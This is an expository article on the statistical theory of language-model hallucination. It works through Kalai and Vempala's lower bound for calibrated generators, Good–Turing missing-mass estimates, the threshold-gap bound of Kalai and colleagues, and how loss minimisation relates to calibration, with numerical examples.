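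$g(y)$ is a poor estimate of the probability that $y$ is true. With $g(y)$ as the confidence score, the Mixed generator has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. The Exact generator has a higher ECE, 0.72, although it never produces a false claim. The Uniform generator, which hallucinates most, has the lowest ECE of the three, at 0.50. The mismatch is more extreme in a larger world. If text contains a billion equally common true claims, a perfect copy of the text distribution produces each with probability one in a billion, and all of them are true.

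A different score can be perfectly calibrated for the same generator. Suppose the Mixed generator's claims A and B get a score of 1 and the other four get 0.5. The average doubt is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which equals the hallucination rate, as calibration requires. The same scores are calibrated for the Skewed generator too, with an average doubt of 10%. Neither kind of calibration implies the other, since a generator with a Mis of 0.2 can have perfectly calibrated confidence scores and a generator with a Mis of zero can have very poorly calibrated ones.

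The formula for Mis does not include whether a claim is true. If claim A were a popular myth repeated in 40% of documents, the Exact generator would still be calibrated, and 40% of its claims would be false. Kalai and Vempala rule this out by assuming that the text contains no errors. Das and Srivastava say that the framework has no semantic notion of truth and treats whatever the text distribution can produce as a fact, so for a model trained on text drawn from Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia counts as a fact. In this theory, the truth of a claim depends only on whether $p(y)$ is above zero, while calibration depends on how large $p(y)$ is.

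Frequencies can also be wrong when no answer is false. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that Llama-2-13B-chat, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, gives "5" a probability of over 60%. Measured against equal chances for all ten numbers, the model's Mis is at least 0.5. For these tasks, Hu and colleagues want the output to match the requested distribution, which is a stricter standard than Kalai and Vempala's. If a user asks for flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and the model produces heads and tails equally often, it fails Hu and colleagues' test but passes Kalai and Vempala's, because an even split is a coarsening of 70–30.

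Miao and Kearns define calibration in words as a truth rate but compute it from frequencies, so their experimental results are evidence about frequencies. The two versions give different results for the Mixed generator, which fails the verbal definition but has a Mis of zero by the formula.

### When the two definitions coincide

The definitions are easy to confuse because they are equivalent in one common setting. Kalai and colleagues extend the theory to prompts. A prompt $c$ is drawn from a distribution, the generator gives the response $r$ with probability $g(r \mid c)$, and $p(r \mid c)$ is how often $r$ follows $c$ in text. The natural version of generative calibration groups prompt-response pairs by $g(r \mid c)$ and requires the average of $p(r \mid c)$ in each group to equal that group's value of $g(r \mid c)$.

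Now assume that each prompt has exactly one right answer and that text always gives it. Then $p(r \mid c)$ is 1 if $r$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of a list of ones and zeros is the fraction of ones, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(r \mid c) \mid g(r \mid c) = z\,] = \Pr[\,r \text{ is right} \mid g(r \mid c) = z\,]$$

Generative calibration requires the left side to equal $z$. Confidence calibration, with $g(r \mid c)$ as the score, requires the right side to equal $z$. The two conditions are therefore the same.

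The sampling test of Nakkiran and colleagues falls under generative calibration. They define calibration against a distribution of reference completions, so in general it depends on how often completions occur in that distribution. But their trivia and mathematics questions each have one reference answer, so matching the reference means being correct. They also require calibration only for the most common answer to each question, which is weaker than requiring it for all responses.

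Even in this setting, only perfect calibration carries over from one definition to the other, and a generator with a small error under one can have a large error under the other. For example, a generator asked for a birthday might always avoid the right answer and pick one of the other 364 dates at random. Its ECE is below 0.003, because its responses are never true and each has a score of only 1/364. Its Mis is 1, the largest possible value, because the text puts all its probability on the one date that the generator never produces.

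This limits what researchers can conclude when they substitute one measure for the other. Uzunoglu and colleagues use Kalai and Vempala's error term in their theory of how models discover new materials, but in their experiments they measure the ECE of answer frequencies among sixteen sampled responses to each prompt. Since each prompt has a single target formula, ECE is a reasonable check on whether calibration changes from one training set to another, but a low ECE would not show that the term in their theorems is small.

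The equivalence fails when the text contains "I don't know" (IDK). In Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, text gives the right answer to prompt $c$ with probability $\alpha_c$ and IDK otherwise. Suppose $\alpha_c$ is 0.6 for every prompt. A generator that has narrowed each birthday down to two dates, one of them right, might give each date a probability of 0.3 and IDK a probability of 0.4. The generator is calibrated because these match the average probabilities in the text, which are (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 for the dates and 0.4 for IDK. But the dates it produces with probability 0.3 are right half the time.

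If no group contains both answers and IDK replies, the average of $p$ over a group of answers is the fraction that are right multiplied by the average $\alpha_c$ of the right ones. When every prompt is answered equally often in text, dividing the score by $\alpha_c$ corrects it, for example 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. When some questions draw many more IDK replies than others, the right divisor can differ from group to group, and it can't be determined from the generator's probabilities alone.

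Other departures from the assumption have similar effects. If text names the eight planets of the solar system equally often when a planet is asked for, a generator that matches the text gives each a probability of 12.5%, even though all eight answers are right. If 30% of the answers to a question in text are the same wrong answer, a generator calibrated to the text gives that answer a probability of 30%, but it has no chance of being true.

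### Measuring it

Calculating Mis for a real model requires the text's total for each group and the generator's probability for each claim. The totals are easier, because a researcher can draw fresh documents, extract their claims and count how many fall into each group, without estimating $p(y)$ for any single claim. But assigning a claim to its group requires knowing $g(y)$, which is a sum over every possible wording of the claim.

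Kalai and Vempala list among their work's limitations that miscalibration "may be intractable to measure" for this reason. They accept this in exchange for a definition that ignores wording, and they suggest testing the theory in artificial settings where each fact has one standard description. Their lower bound subtracts Mis, so the theorem gives no number for a particular chatbot unless someone can at least bound Mis.

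Hu and colleagues are more optimistic about estimating such sums by sampling, though they concede that the result's reliability depends on how the reference distribution is defined. Sampling works for a short question because a few answers usually account for most of the probability, but it is much less practical for the unprompted claims in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. A claim with a probability of one in a million appears about ten times in ten million samples, and most claims are surely rarer. Sampling therefore works best for questions with a few possible answers, where the two definitions often nearly coincide anyway.

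Miao and Kearns built an artificial dataset of facts about films, written in a fixed format (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year). They chose how often each fact would occur, so they knew $p$. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and could calculate $g$ for any statement by multiplying six probabilities. Knowing both $p$ and $g$, they could compute Mis directly. They used logarithmic bins with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and adaptive bins gave indistinguishable results.

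When $p$ is unknown, they propose a substitute for Mis that compares each bin's share of the training sample with its share of the generator's output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which gives about 200 bins, their allowance for sampling error is about 0.027 for 100,000 training statements. The same formula gives about 0.085 for 10,000. In their bigram experiments, the substitute and the true Mis rose and fell together.

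Using the training sample in place of the text distribution is risky, though, because the generator has learned from that sample. Suppose the training sample in the six-claim world consists of five documents, two stating A, one B and two C. A generator that copies random training documents produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Its divergence from the sample is zero, but its Mis is 0.2, because claim D makes up a fifth of the text and happened not to be in the sample.

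## Why calibrated generators trained on finite text state falsehoods

The five-document sample in the last example misses claim D, which makes up a fifth of the text. A calibrated generator must give D some probability, but a program that has seen only the sample cannot tell D from the false claims E and F. Suppose it gives a fifth of its output to these three unseen claims, split equally. It is then perfectly calibrated but states a falsehood 13% of the time. In a realistic world, unseen falsehoods outnumber unseen facts by far more than two to one, so almost the whole fifth would be false. Kalai and Vempala turned this argument into a theorem that holds for every training method.

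### The premises

The theorem is about a generator that some program builds from $n$ training documents. It has five premises:

1. Each document is an independent draw from one fixed text distribution.
2. Each document states at most one claim.
3. The text contains no errors. The set $F$ of facts consists of the claims that have some chance of appearing in text, plus the empty claim. All other claims belong to the set $H$ of falsehoods.
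4. Falsehoods far outnumber facts. For instance, there are vastly more plausible citations than real ones.
5. The training text gives no way of telling unseen claims apart.

The fifth premise has two parts. A world has regular facts if, given the training text, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. It has regular probabilities if, given the training text, every unseen claim $y$ has the same expected $p(y)$. A world can have regular facts without regular probabilities. For example, an unseen claim about a celebrity and one about a private person may be equally likely to be true, but the claim about the celebrity, if true, would appear in far more documents.

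A claim can have a probability of being true only if the facts are uncertain. Kalai and Vempala therefore assume that the world, meaning the text distribution and the facts that come with it, is picked at random from a range of possible ones. The training documents are then drawn from that distribution. Without the random choice of world, the theorem would be false, because for any fixed world some program outputs that world's Exact generator whatever its training text, though it would fail in almost every other world. The theorem guarantees that the bound holds with high probability when both the world and the training text are random.

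The fifth premise holds exactly if the facts are a fixed number of claims drawn at random and put in random order, with the fact in position $i$ appearing in proportion to $i^{-k}$. With $k = 0$, all facts are equally common. With $k = 1$, the second fact is half as common as the first, and the third is a third as common. The training text shows which of the seen facts are common, but it contains no information about which unseen claims are true.

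### Missing mass and facts seen once

Write $U$ for the set of unseen claims. The missing mass $p(U)$ is the probability that a fresh document states a fact absent from the training text. Nobody can calculate it directly without knowing $p$, but a simple count gives a good estimate. The monofact rate is

$$\hat m = \frac{\text{number of facts seen exactly once in training}}{n}$$

Only B appears exactly once in the five-document sample, so the monofact rate is 1/5. The missing mass, which is D's share of the text, happens to be 1/5 as well.

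This is the Good–Turing estimate, which comes from wartime codebreaking. As McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, operators of the German navy's Enigma machine chose a three-letter sequence from a book that listed all of them in random order. They chose some sequences more often than others, because a book tends to fall open at the same pages and people tend to pick the top entry. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to have been used before. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953.

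The estimate works because the training documents are independent draws, so checking one of them against the rest is as good a test as checking a fresh document. If a document's claim appears in none of the others, it would have been new to anyone who had read only those. The share of documents for which this is true is exactly the monofact rate.

The algebra confirms this. A claim is absent from all $n$ documents with probability $(1-p(y))^n$, and it appears exactly once with probability $n\,p(y)(1-p(y))^{n-1}$. Therefore

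$$\mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_y p(y)(1-p(y))^{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat m] = \sum_y p(y)(1-p(y))^{n-1}$$

The sums differ only by a factor of $1-p(y)$ in each term. McAllester and Schapire prove that the monofact rate is on average too high by at most $1/n$. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the rate's worst-case mean squared error between $0.608/n$ and $0.617/n$. With a million documents, the typical error is therefore less than 0.001, whatever the text distribution.

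### The lower bound

Under the five premises, for any training program and any failure probability $\eta$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \hat m \;-\; \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) \;-\; \frac{3|F|}{\eta\,|H|} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

Mis is the generator's miscalibration, as before. The third term is small if falsehoods far outnumber facts, and the fourth allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

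Suppose the training text has 1 million documents, and 200,000 facts appear in it exactly once. Suppose also that there are 1 million facts in all and $10^{12}$ falsehoods, and that a 1% risk of failure is acceptable.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Monofact rate | 200,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| Sparsity of facts | 3 × 10⁶ / (0.01 × 10¹²) | 0.0003 |
| Sampling error | √(6 ln 600 / 10⁶) | 0.0062 |
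| Lower bound | 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 − Mis | 0.1935 − Mis |

A perfectly calibrated generator would thus state a falsehood in at least 19.3% of its documents, even though its training text contained no errors. The last two terms of the formula subtract less than one percentage point. Miao and Kearns also call them negligible for realistic amounts of data, so the monofact rate and the miscalibration determine the bound. The sampling term matters more for small training sets and would be 0.062 with 10,000 documents.

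### The proof

The setup so far draws the world at random, then the training text, and the program then builds a generator $g$. The proof instead starts with the training text, which determines $g$, and then draws the world from those still possible given that text. The joint probabilities are the same in either order, but in the second, $g$ is a fixed list of numbers while the truth of every unseen claim is still undetermined.

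The training text contains only facts, so every falsehood is unseen. The hallucination rate is therefore the probability that the generator gives to unseen claims, minus the part that goes to unseen facts:

$$g(H) = g(U) - g(F \cap U)$$

By the definition of total variation distance, $g(U)$ is at least $\bar p(U) - \mathrm{Mis}$, where $\bar p$ is the text distribution averaged within the generator's groups. Substituting this gives

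$$g(H) \;\ge\; p(U) - \mathrm{Mis} - \underbrace{\bigl(p(U) - \bar p(U)\bigr)}_{\text{lost in averaging}} - \underbrace{g(F \cap U)}_{\text{lucky guesses}}$$

What remains is to show that the two labelled terms are tiny.

Averaging can move probability from unseen claims to seen ones, but only in a group that contains both. Suppose a group has three unseen claims with a total probability of 0.03 and one seen claim with a probability close to zero. After averaging, each of the four has about 0.0075, and the unseen claims' total drops to about 0.0225. In general, each seen claim takes at most the average probability of the unseen claims in its group. In the worked example, a missing mass of about 0.2 is spread over some $10^{12}$ unseen claims. Because the probabilities are regular, each unseen claim has the same expected probability, about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. At most a million claims have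 been seen, so the unseen claims' expected total loss is at most about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

The lucky guesses are where the program's skill might be expected to help. Their expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(F\cap U)] = \sum_{y \in U} g(y)\,\Pr[\,y \text{ is true} \mid \text{training text}\,]$$

When facts are regular, the probability on the right is the same for every unseen claim, so it doesn't matter whether the generator concentrates its guesses on one claim or spreads them over a billion. This probability is at most $|F|/|H|$, which is one in a million here.

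The two terms together have an expected value of at most $2|F|/|H|$, or 0.000002. Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality to get from this average to a statement about a single world. Under this inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$. They allow a failure probability of $2\eta/3$ for this step, which changes the bound from $2|F|/|H|$ to $3|F|/(\eta|H|)$. They allow the remaining $\eta/3$ for replacing the missing mass with the monofact rate.

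### From repeating to inventing

A simple family of generators shows the trade-off between calibration and falsehood. Each member gives a total probability $\lambda$ to the unseen claims, spread evenly, and spreads the remaining $1-\lambda$ evenly over the facts it has seen. There are then two groups, seen and unseen, and the miscalibration is

$$\mathrm{Mis} = \tfrac12\,|p(U)-\lambda| + \tfrac12\,\bigl|(1-p(U))-(1-\lambda)\bigr| = |p(U) - \lambda|$$

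Almost all unseen claims are false, so the hallucination rate is about $\lambda$. The table shows some members of the family in the worked example, with the missing mass set to exactly 0.2.

| λ | Mis | Lower bound | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | none | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.35% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.35% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 19.35% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | none | 40% |

At $\lambda = 0$ the generator only repeats facts from its training text, so it never states a falsehood, and its miscalibration equals the missing mass. As $\lambda$ increases to 0.2, hallucination rises by one percentage point for each percentage point that miscalibration falls, and the actual hallucination rate stays within a percentage point of the bound. Beyond 0.2, both miscalibration and hallucination increase. The bound is then weak because it counts all miscalibration as reducing hallucination.

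The formula holds except when $\lambda$ is so close to 1 that seen and unseen claims have the same probability. The two groups then merge and Mis drops to zero. This is the uniform generator again, so a calibrated generator's hallucination rate can be far above the monofact rate.

Kalai and Vempala use one member of the family to show that the lower bound can't be made much higher. They set $\lambda$ equal to the monofact rate $\hat m$, which a program can calculate from its training text. That generator's hallucination rate is at most $\hat m$, and with probability at least $1-\eta$ its miscalibration is at most $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\eta)/n}$. In the worked example, these limits are 20% and 0.0073. At that miscalibration the lower bound is 18.6%, so the generator's hallucination rate lies between 18.6% and 20%. The two upper limits don't depend on the fourth and fifth premises, so whatever the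 world is like, some nearly calibrated generator hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate.

Kalai and Vempala use this generator only to show where the limit is, and they admit that it is neither efficient nor a good language model. It states a fact it has seen a thousand times no more often than one it has seen once.

### Claims the theorem doesn't reach

The bound is low for facts that training text repeats. Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but Kalai and Vempala point out that a real publication usually appears many times, in its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. Few references appear only once, so calibration does not require a model to invent them. They suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles. If so, looking up references in a database during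 generation should help, even if the database comes entirely from the training text.

The theorem also has a version that covers several kinds of claim at once, with a separate monofact rate for each. Suppose that 100,000 of the million documents report what somebody had for lunch and that half of those reports appear only once. The monofact rate for lunches is 0.05. With two kinds of claim and the same ratio of facts to falsehoods as before, the bound is 0.043 minus the miscalibration for lunches. If the generator is calibrated, at least 4.3% of everything it writes is a false lunch report, although lunches make up only a tenth of its output. If another 100,000 documents give references, and 1,000 of those references appear only once, the monofact rate for references is 0.001 and the theorem sets no minimum for false references.

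Few well-known facts appear only once in a text as large as the web, but Kalai and Vempala note that records of public meetings contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. They add that in many collections of data, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

The fifth premise also excludes systematic claims, since a program that has learned the rule can tell which unseen ones are true.

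The theorem also assumes that the generator writes without a prompt, or always with the same one. Kalai and Vempala observe that varying the prompts can raise or lower the hallucination rate. If the prompts already contain all the facts and the model adds only an ending, it need not state anything false. A prompt that asks for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", who don't exist, may have no true continuation except a refusal. A program can in principle check summaries against their sources and discard false ones, so there is no clear statistical reason for a model to state falsehoods when summarizing. Kalai and colleagues later adapted the Good–Turing argument to prompts and to training text that contains "I don't know".

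A model can predict text well, as measured by cross-entropy loss, without hallucinating often. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates in less than 1% of its documents. Its cross-entropy loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. But it is badly miscalibrated unless nearly all text is free of claims. This is one reason the theorem is about calibration rather than loss.

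### Objections to the premises

Real documents are not independent, since they copy one another, cluster around events and change over time. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this and reply that they want to show that hallucination arises even under ideal conditions. A better defence is that the proof needs independence only to estimate the missing mass, and the rest of the argument works for any training text that meets the other premises.

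The Good–Turing estimate can fail badly, though, when claims come in runs. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) gives an example in which each item in a sequence usually repeats the one before it and is only occasionally a fresh draw. If fresh draws make up 1% of a million items, and there are ten million equally common claims, the sequence contains only about 10,000 different claims and the missing mass is 99.9%. But the expected Good–Turing estimate is at most 1%, because hardly any claim appears just once. The paper corrects for this by comparing each item only with items outside a window around it.

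In that example the estimate is too low, which makes the bound weak but still true. Removing duplicates can make the estimate too high. If forty websites carry the same press release and a developer keeps one copy, a widely published fact counts as seen once. The monofact rate and any bound calculated from it are then too high for the original text.

Kalai and Vempala limit each document to one claim. They write at one point that they could remove this limit with more notation, but in their list of limitations they concede that several facts in one document might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case the bounds would not apply. Facts also overlap. A report that a woman had lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday implies that she has eaten there, a second claim that the training text settles without stating it.

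The premise that the training text contains no errors is the least realistic but also the least harmful, since the errors a model copies add to those it invents. This premise also counts as false any claim that nobody would ever write down. If a generator correctly guesses what a stranger had for lunch, and no document would ever have mentioned it, the guess is a hallucination under the theorem. Kalai and Vempala reply that the set of facts could be defined separately from the text without changing the results. The fourth premise would then have to hold for all true claims, not just those that people write down. It does hold for lunches, since each meal has one true description and a great many false ones.

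The fourth premise rules out questions with few possible answers. If the only possible claims are that a stranger is left-handed or right-handed, one of them is true, and a guess can easily be right. Even birthdays are a problem for the bound. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so $|F|/|H|$ is 1/364. At $\eta = 0.01$, the third term of the bound is then 0.82, which more than cancels a monofact rate of 0.2. The bound is this loose because of Markov's inequality, not because of the underlying argument. The average loss from lucky guesses and averaging is only about 2/365, or half a percentage point, and the actual loss will usually be close to that if the generator spreads its guesses over many strangers.

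Birthdays also violate the fifth premise slightly. Once the training text gives someone's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly false for that person, while each date for an unmentioned person could still be true. To cover such cases, Kalai and Vempala define semi-regular worlds, in which no unseen claim is more than $r$ times as likely to be true as the average unseen claim. They impose the same limit on expected probabilities. This multiplies the third term of the bound by $r$. In the worked example, $r = 100$ raises that term to 0.03 and lowers the bound to 0.164 − Mis, and $r = 1{,}000$ makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

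In their example of a semi-regular world, each person has one lunch on each date, with a random food at a random place. Here $r$ can be as large as the number of people times the number of dates, because in the worst case the training text has left only one lunch unknown. With 1,000 people, 365 dates, 1,000 foods and 1,000 places, the third term could exceed 100, which would make the bound useless. The main inequality in the proof avoids this problem because it doesn't use $r$. It uses the probability that the most likely unseen claim is true, which in this world is never more than one in a million. Applied directly, it gives a third term of 0.0003, as in the worked example. The theorem does become weaker when many people eat predictably, because a program could learn their habits.

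The assumption of regular probabilities is harder to defend than that of regular facts, since some facts are more newsworthy than others. If only regular facts hold, the third term is multiplied by $n$. In the worked example it becomes 300, and reducing it to 0.01 would take $3 \times 10^{16}$ falsehoods instead of $10^{12}$. Das and Srivastava note the odd implication that a large enough training text might eliminate hallucination. They have since proved bounds that need only regular facts and do not weaken in this way.

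The most serious objection to the fifth premise is that it doesn't account for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under the original premises, any program would have only a tiny chance of stating an unseen truth. Yet scientists regularly make conjectures much better than random guesses, and so do language models. They argue that calling every discovery a systematic fact doesn't answer the objection, because many discoveries begin as plausible guesses rather than deductions.

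They therefore divide the unseen claims into two groups. Most remain indistinguishable from one another, as before. The rest form a frontier of candidates that the training text makes plausible but does not settle, and each has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. A generator can then expect between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$ discoveries for every falsehood it states from the frontier. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, it can expect one discovery per falsehood.

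A frontier lowers the minimum hallucination rate, but not to zero. Suppose 20% of a generator's output is unseen claims, half of them from a frontier where candidates have an even chance of being true and the rest almost all false. Its expected hallucination rate is then about 15% instead of 20%. To get close to zero, its unseen claims would have to be almost certainly true, which means the training text would already have nearly settled them. The size of the effect depends on the subject, since chemistry has a frontier but strangers' birthdays probably don't.

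### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proves a bound on the rate of hallucination. The bound applies only to the extent that the generator is calibrated, though the title is easy to read as a statement about all language models. Developers can give up calibration in post-training, and in the conference version Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". They note that it is inevitable in a trivial sense, because a model that gives every string some probability will sometimes produce a false one. They bound the rate because false strings don't matter if their probability is small enough.

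More training text can also lower the bound by reducing the missing mass. If there are a million equally common facts, the missing mass is about 37% after a million documents, 0.7% after five million and 0.005% after ten million. Rare facts make it fall much more slowly, and people create new ones every day. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in reply to proofs from computability theory that every language model must make errors on infinitely many inputs. It shows that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can still make the probability of hallucination negligible, although it doesn't claim that anyone could realistically assemble such data.

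## A bound that needs calibration at only one threshold

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound subtracts the miscalibration Mis, which is nearly impossible to measure for a real chatbot. The bound also doesn't cover prompts or the reply "I don't know" (IDK). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that covers both. Instead of Mis, it subtracts the threshold gap δ, which compares the model with the text distribution at a single probability threshold. The proof starts from classification rather than unseen facts. It shows that a generator can be used to sort valid responses from wrong ones, and that the generator's error rate is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes.

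### Using a generator to classify responses

Suppose users' prompts and the prompts in the training text come from the same fixed distribution. Each prompt has a finite list of plausible responses, some valid and the rest wrong. IDK counts as valid. A response can make many claims and is wrong if any of them is false, so the error rate is a share of responses rather than of claims. As in the earlier theorem, the training text contains no errors.

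Kalai and colleagues then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid:

1. Draw a prompt $c$.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, take a response to $c$ from the text distribution. On tails, pick one of the wrong responses to $c$, all equally likely.
3. Show the prompt and the response to a classifier, which has to label the response valid or wrong.

Any generator can serve as the classifier if we label a response $r$ to a prompt $c$ valid when its probability $g(r \mid c)$ is above $1/K$, where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong responses that any prompt has. Blind guessing would give each response a probability of roughly $1/K$, so a response is labelled valid when the generator gives it more probability than blind guessing would.

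In an invented example, every prompt asks for someone's birthday. The text gives the right date 80% of the time and IDK 20% of the time. For a quarter of the questions, weighted by how often people ask them, the training text never gives a date. The generator imitates the text for birthdays that appear in the training text. For the others, it outputs IDK 20% of the time and a random date the rest of the time.

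Each prompt has 364 wrong responses, so the threshold is 1/364, or 0.275%. For an unseen birthday, each date has a probability of 0.8/365, or 0.219%. The rule therefore labels all 365 dates as wrong, including the correct one, but makes no other mistakes. These correct dates make up 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the text and therefore 10% of the test, which is the misclassification rate.

### The theorem and its proof

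Let $k$ be the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has. Let $A$ be the set of prompt-response pairs above the threshold, and write $g(A)$ and $p(A)$ for the shares of the generator's output and of the text that fall in $A$. The threshold gap is $\delta = |g(A) - p(A)|$, and the theorem is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{k}{K} \;-\; \delta$$

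In the birthday example, $k$ is 2, because the right date and IDK are both valid. The responses above the threshold make up 80% of the generator's output and 80% of the text, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.2 − 2/364, or 19.5%, and the actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately.

Above the threshold, the only misclassified responses are wrong ones. Let $\mu(c)$ be the probability of prompt $c$. Half of the test cases for $c$ are split evenly among at least $K$ wrong responses, so each wrong response appears in the test with probability at most $\mu(c)/2K$. The generator produces each one above the threshold with probability more than $\mu(c)/K$. Its errors above the threshold are therefore at least twice the misclassifications there, however badly calibrated it is.

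Below the threshold, the only misclassified responses are valid ones. Call everything below the threshold $B$. All text is valid and text makes up half the test, so twice the misclassifications here equal $p(B)$. The generator's errors here are $g(B)$ minus its valid output in $B$. That valid output is at most $k/K$, since each prompt has at most $k$ valid responses and those in $B$ have probabilities of at most $1/K$. The proof needs δ only to get from $g(B)$ to $p(B)$:

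$$\text{errors below} \;\ge\; g(B) - \frac{k}{K} \;\ge\; p(B) - \delta - \frac{k}{K}$$

Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

In the last step, the gap weakens the bound only if the generator puts more of its probability above the threshold than the text does. If it puts less there, the same proof works with δ added instead of subtracted.

The theorem holds for every generator and every error-free text distribution, with no random choice of world and no probability of failure. But to get a number from it, someone must first show that the misclassification rate has to be high. Missing information is only one possible reason for a high rate. Kalai and colleagues give an example from cryptography, in which prompts ask for a coded message to be decrypted and the text always answers correctly. The prompt and the secret key together determine the answer, so the claim is systematic rather than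 arbitrary. But if the code is secure, no efficient program that lacks the key can tell right decryptions from wrong ones much better than chance. The misclassification rate is then close to one half, and a generator with a small δ must be wrong almost every time.

### How δ compares with Mis and ECE

δ is the generative calibration error with only two bins, one above the threshold and one below. If Mis groups responses by $g(r \mid c)$, each bin is a union of whole groups, so δ never exceeds Mis. It can be far smaller. Suppose the birthday generator swaps its two frequencies for birthdays it has seen, so that it gives the right date 20% of the time and says IDK 80% of the time. These responses all stay above the threshold, so δ is still zero, but Mis is 0.45. The error rate is still 19.9%, because the swap affects only valid responses, and the new bound is still 19.5%. A bound that subtracted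 Mis would be negative.

A δ of zero at one threshold is a weak condition. The uniform generator, which gives all 365 dates and IDK the same probability, satisfies it because all its responses fall below the threshold. It is wrong 99.5% of the time, as the theorem requires. But a generator with a δ of zero at every threshold has perfect generative calibration.

Kalai and colleagues call δ weaker than the ECE, and it does check less, since the ECE covers every score. But a low ECE does not guarantee a small δ. The generator described earlier that always avoids the right birthday has an ECE close to zero, even if it guesses among only 300 of the 364 wrong dates. In that case, all of its output scores above the threshold of 1/364 and none of the text does, so δ is 1, its largest possible value.

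An auditor can estimate δ from a sample of real responses and a sample of generated ones. The auditor computes the model's probability for each response, finds the share above the threshold in each sample, and takes the difference. With 10,000 responses in each sample, the 95% margin of error is at most 1.4 percentage points. Because the theorem applies to exact strings, the auditor doesn't have to add up the probabilities of every wording of a claim, which Mis requires.

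Kalai and colleagues suggest using training examples for the sample of real responses, but fresh text is safer. For example, a model might repeat the birthdays in its training text and otherwise output IDK. Every reply in the training text and every reply the model generates is then above the threshold, so the estimated gap is zero. But in fresh text, 20% of replies give dates that weren't in the training text and to which the model assigns zero probability, so the true δ is 0.2. The auditor also has to know $K$. It is 364 for a birthday in a fixed format, but nobody can count the plausible but false biographies of a person, so the audit works best for short questions with a known set of possible answers.

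### Why training should make δ small

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, and δ turns out to be a slope of that loss. Suppose a developer multiplies every probability above the threshold by a factor $s$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. Ignoring prompts for simplicity, the new loss is

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,g(A)\bigr)$$

The middle term appears because a share $p(A)$ of the text has become $s$ times as probable. The last term comes from the rescaling. Differentiating at $s = 1$, where the model is unchanged, gives

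$$L'(1) = g(A) - p(A)$$

The size of this slope is δ. With prompts, the developer rescales the probabilities for each prompt separately, and the slope is the same. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ lowers the loss, so the model is not at a local minimum.

The loss $L(s)$ is lowest when the generator's share above the threshold equals the text's. By Pinsker's inequality, choosing that $s$ lowers the loss by at least $2\delta^2$ per response, measured with natural logarithms. This reduction is at least 0.08 for a gap of 0.2, but may be only 0.0008 for a gap of 0.02. Training could easily miss an improvement that small, but a gap of 0.02 hardly affects the bound.

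### When the argument holds

Vempala, presenting the result for Kalai and colleagues in December 2025, said that any local optimum of the loss has this kind of calibration. That is true only if the model can carry out the rescaling, and the original paper limits the argument to classes of models "powerful enough to approximate such simple rescaling".

The condition matters because minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibrated predictions, contrary to a common belief. A proper loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, is one that a forecaster minimises, on average, by stating the true probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that predictions can be miscalibrated even at the lowest loss that a class of models can reach.

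Their counterexample uses logistic regression, which can only fit an S-shaped curve. Half of the points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally common, so the true probability of class 1 is 50%. The best S-curve rises through this region and gives a point at 0.9 a probability of about 79%. Logistic regression can also predict a constant 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss than the best S-curve.

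Scores are calibrated if no adjustment of the finished predictions would lower a loss that only the true probability minimises. For example, if claims with score 0.7 are true 60% of the time, changing 0.7 to 0.6 lowers any such loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for squared error. They consider only gradual adjustments, since a neural network can't easily represent abrupt ones, and measure calibration error with a smoothed relative of the ECE. The largest reduction in loss that a gradual adjustment can achieve is at least the square of this calibration error and at most twice the error. They prove a similar result for cross-entropy.

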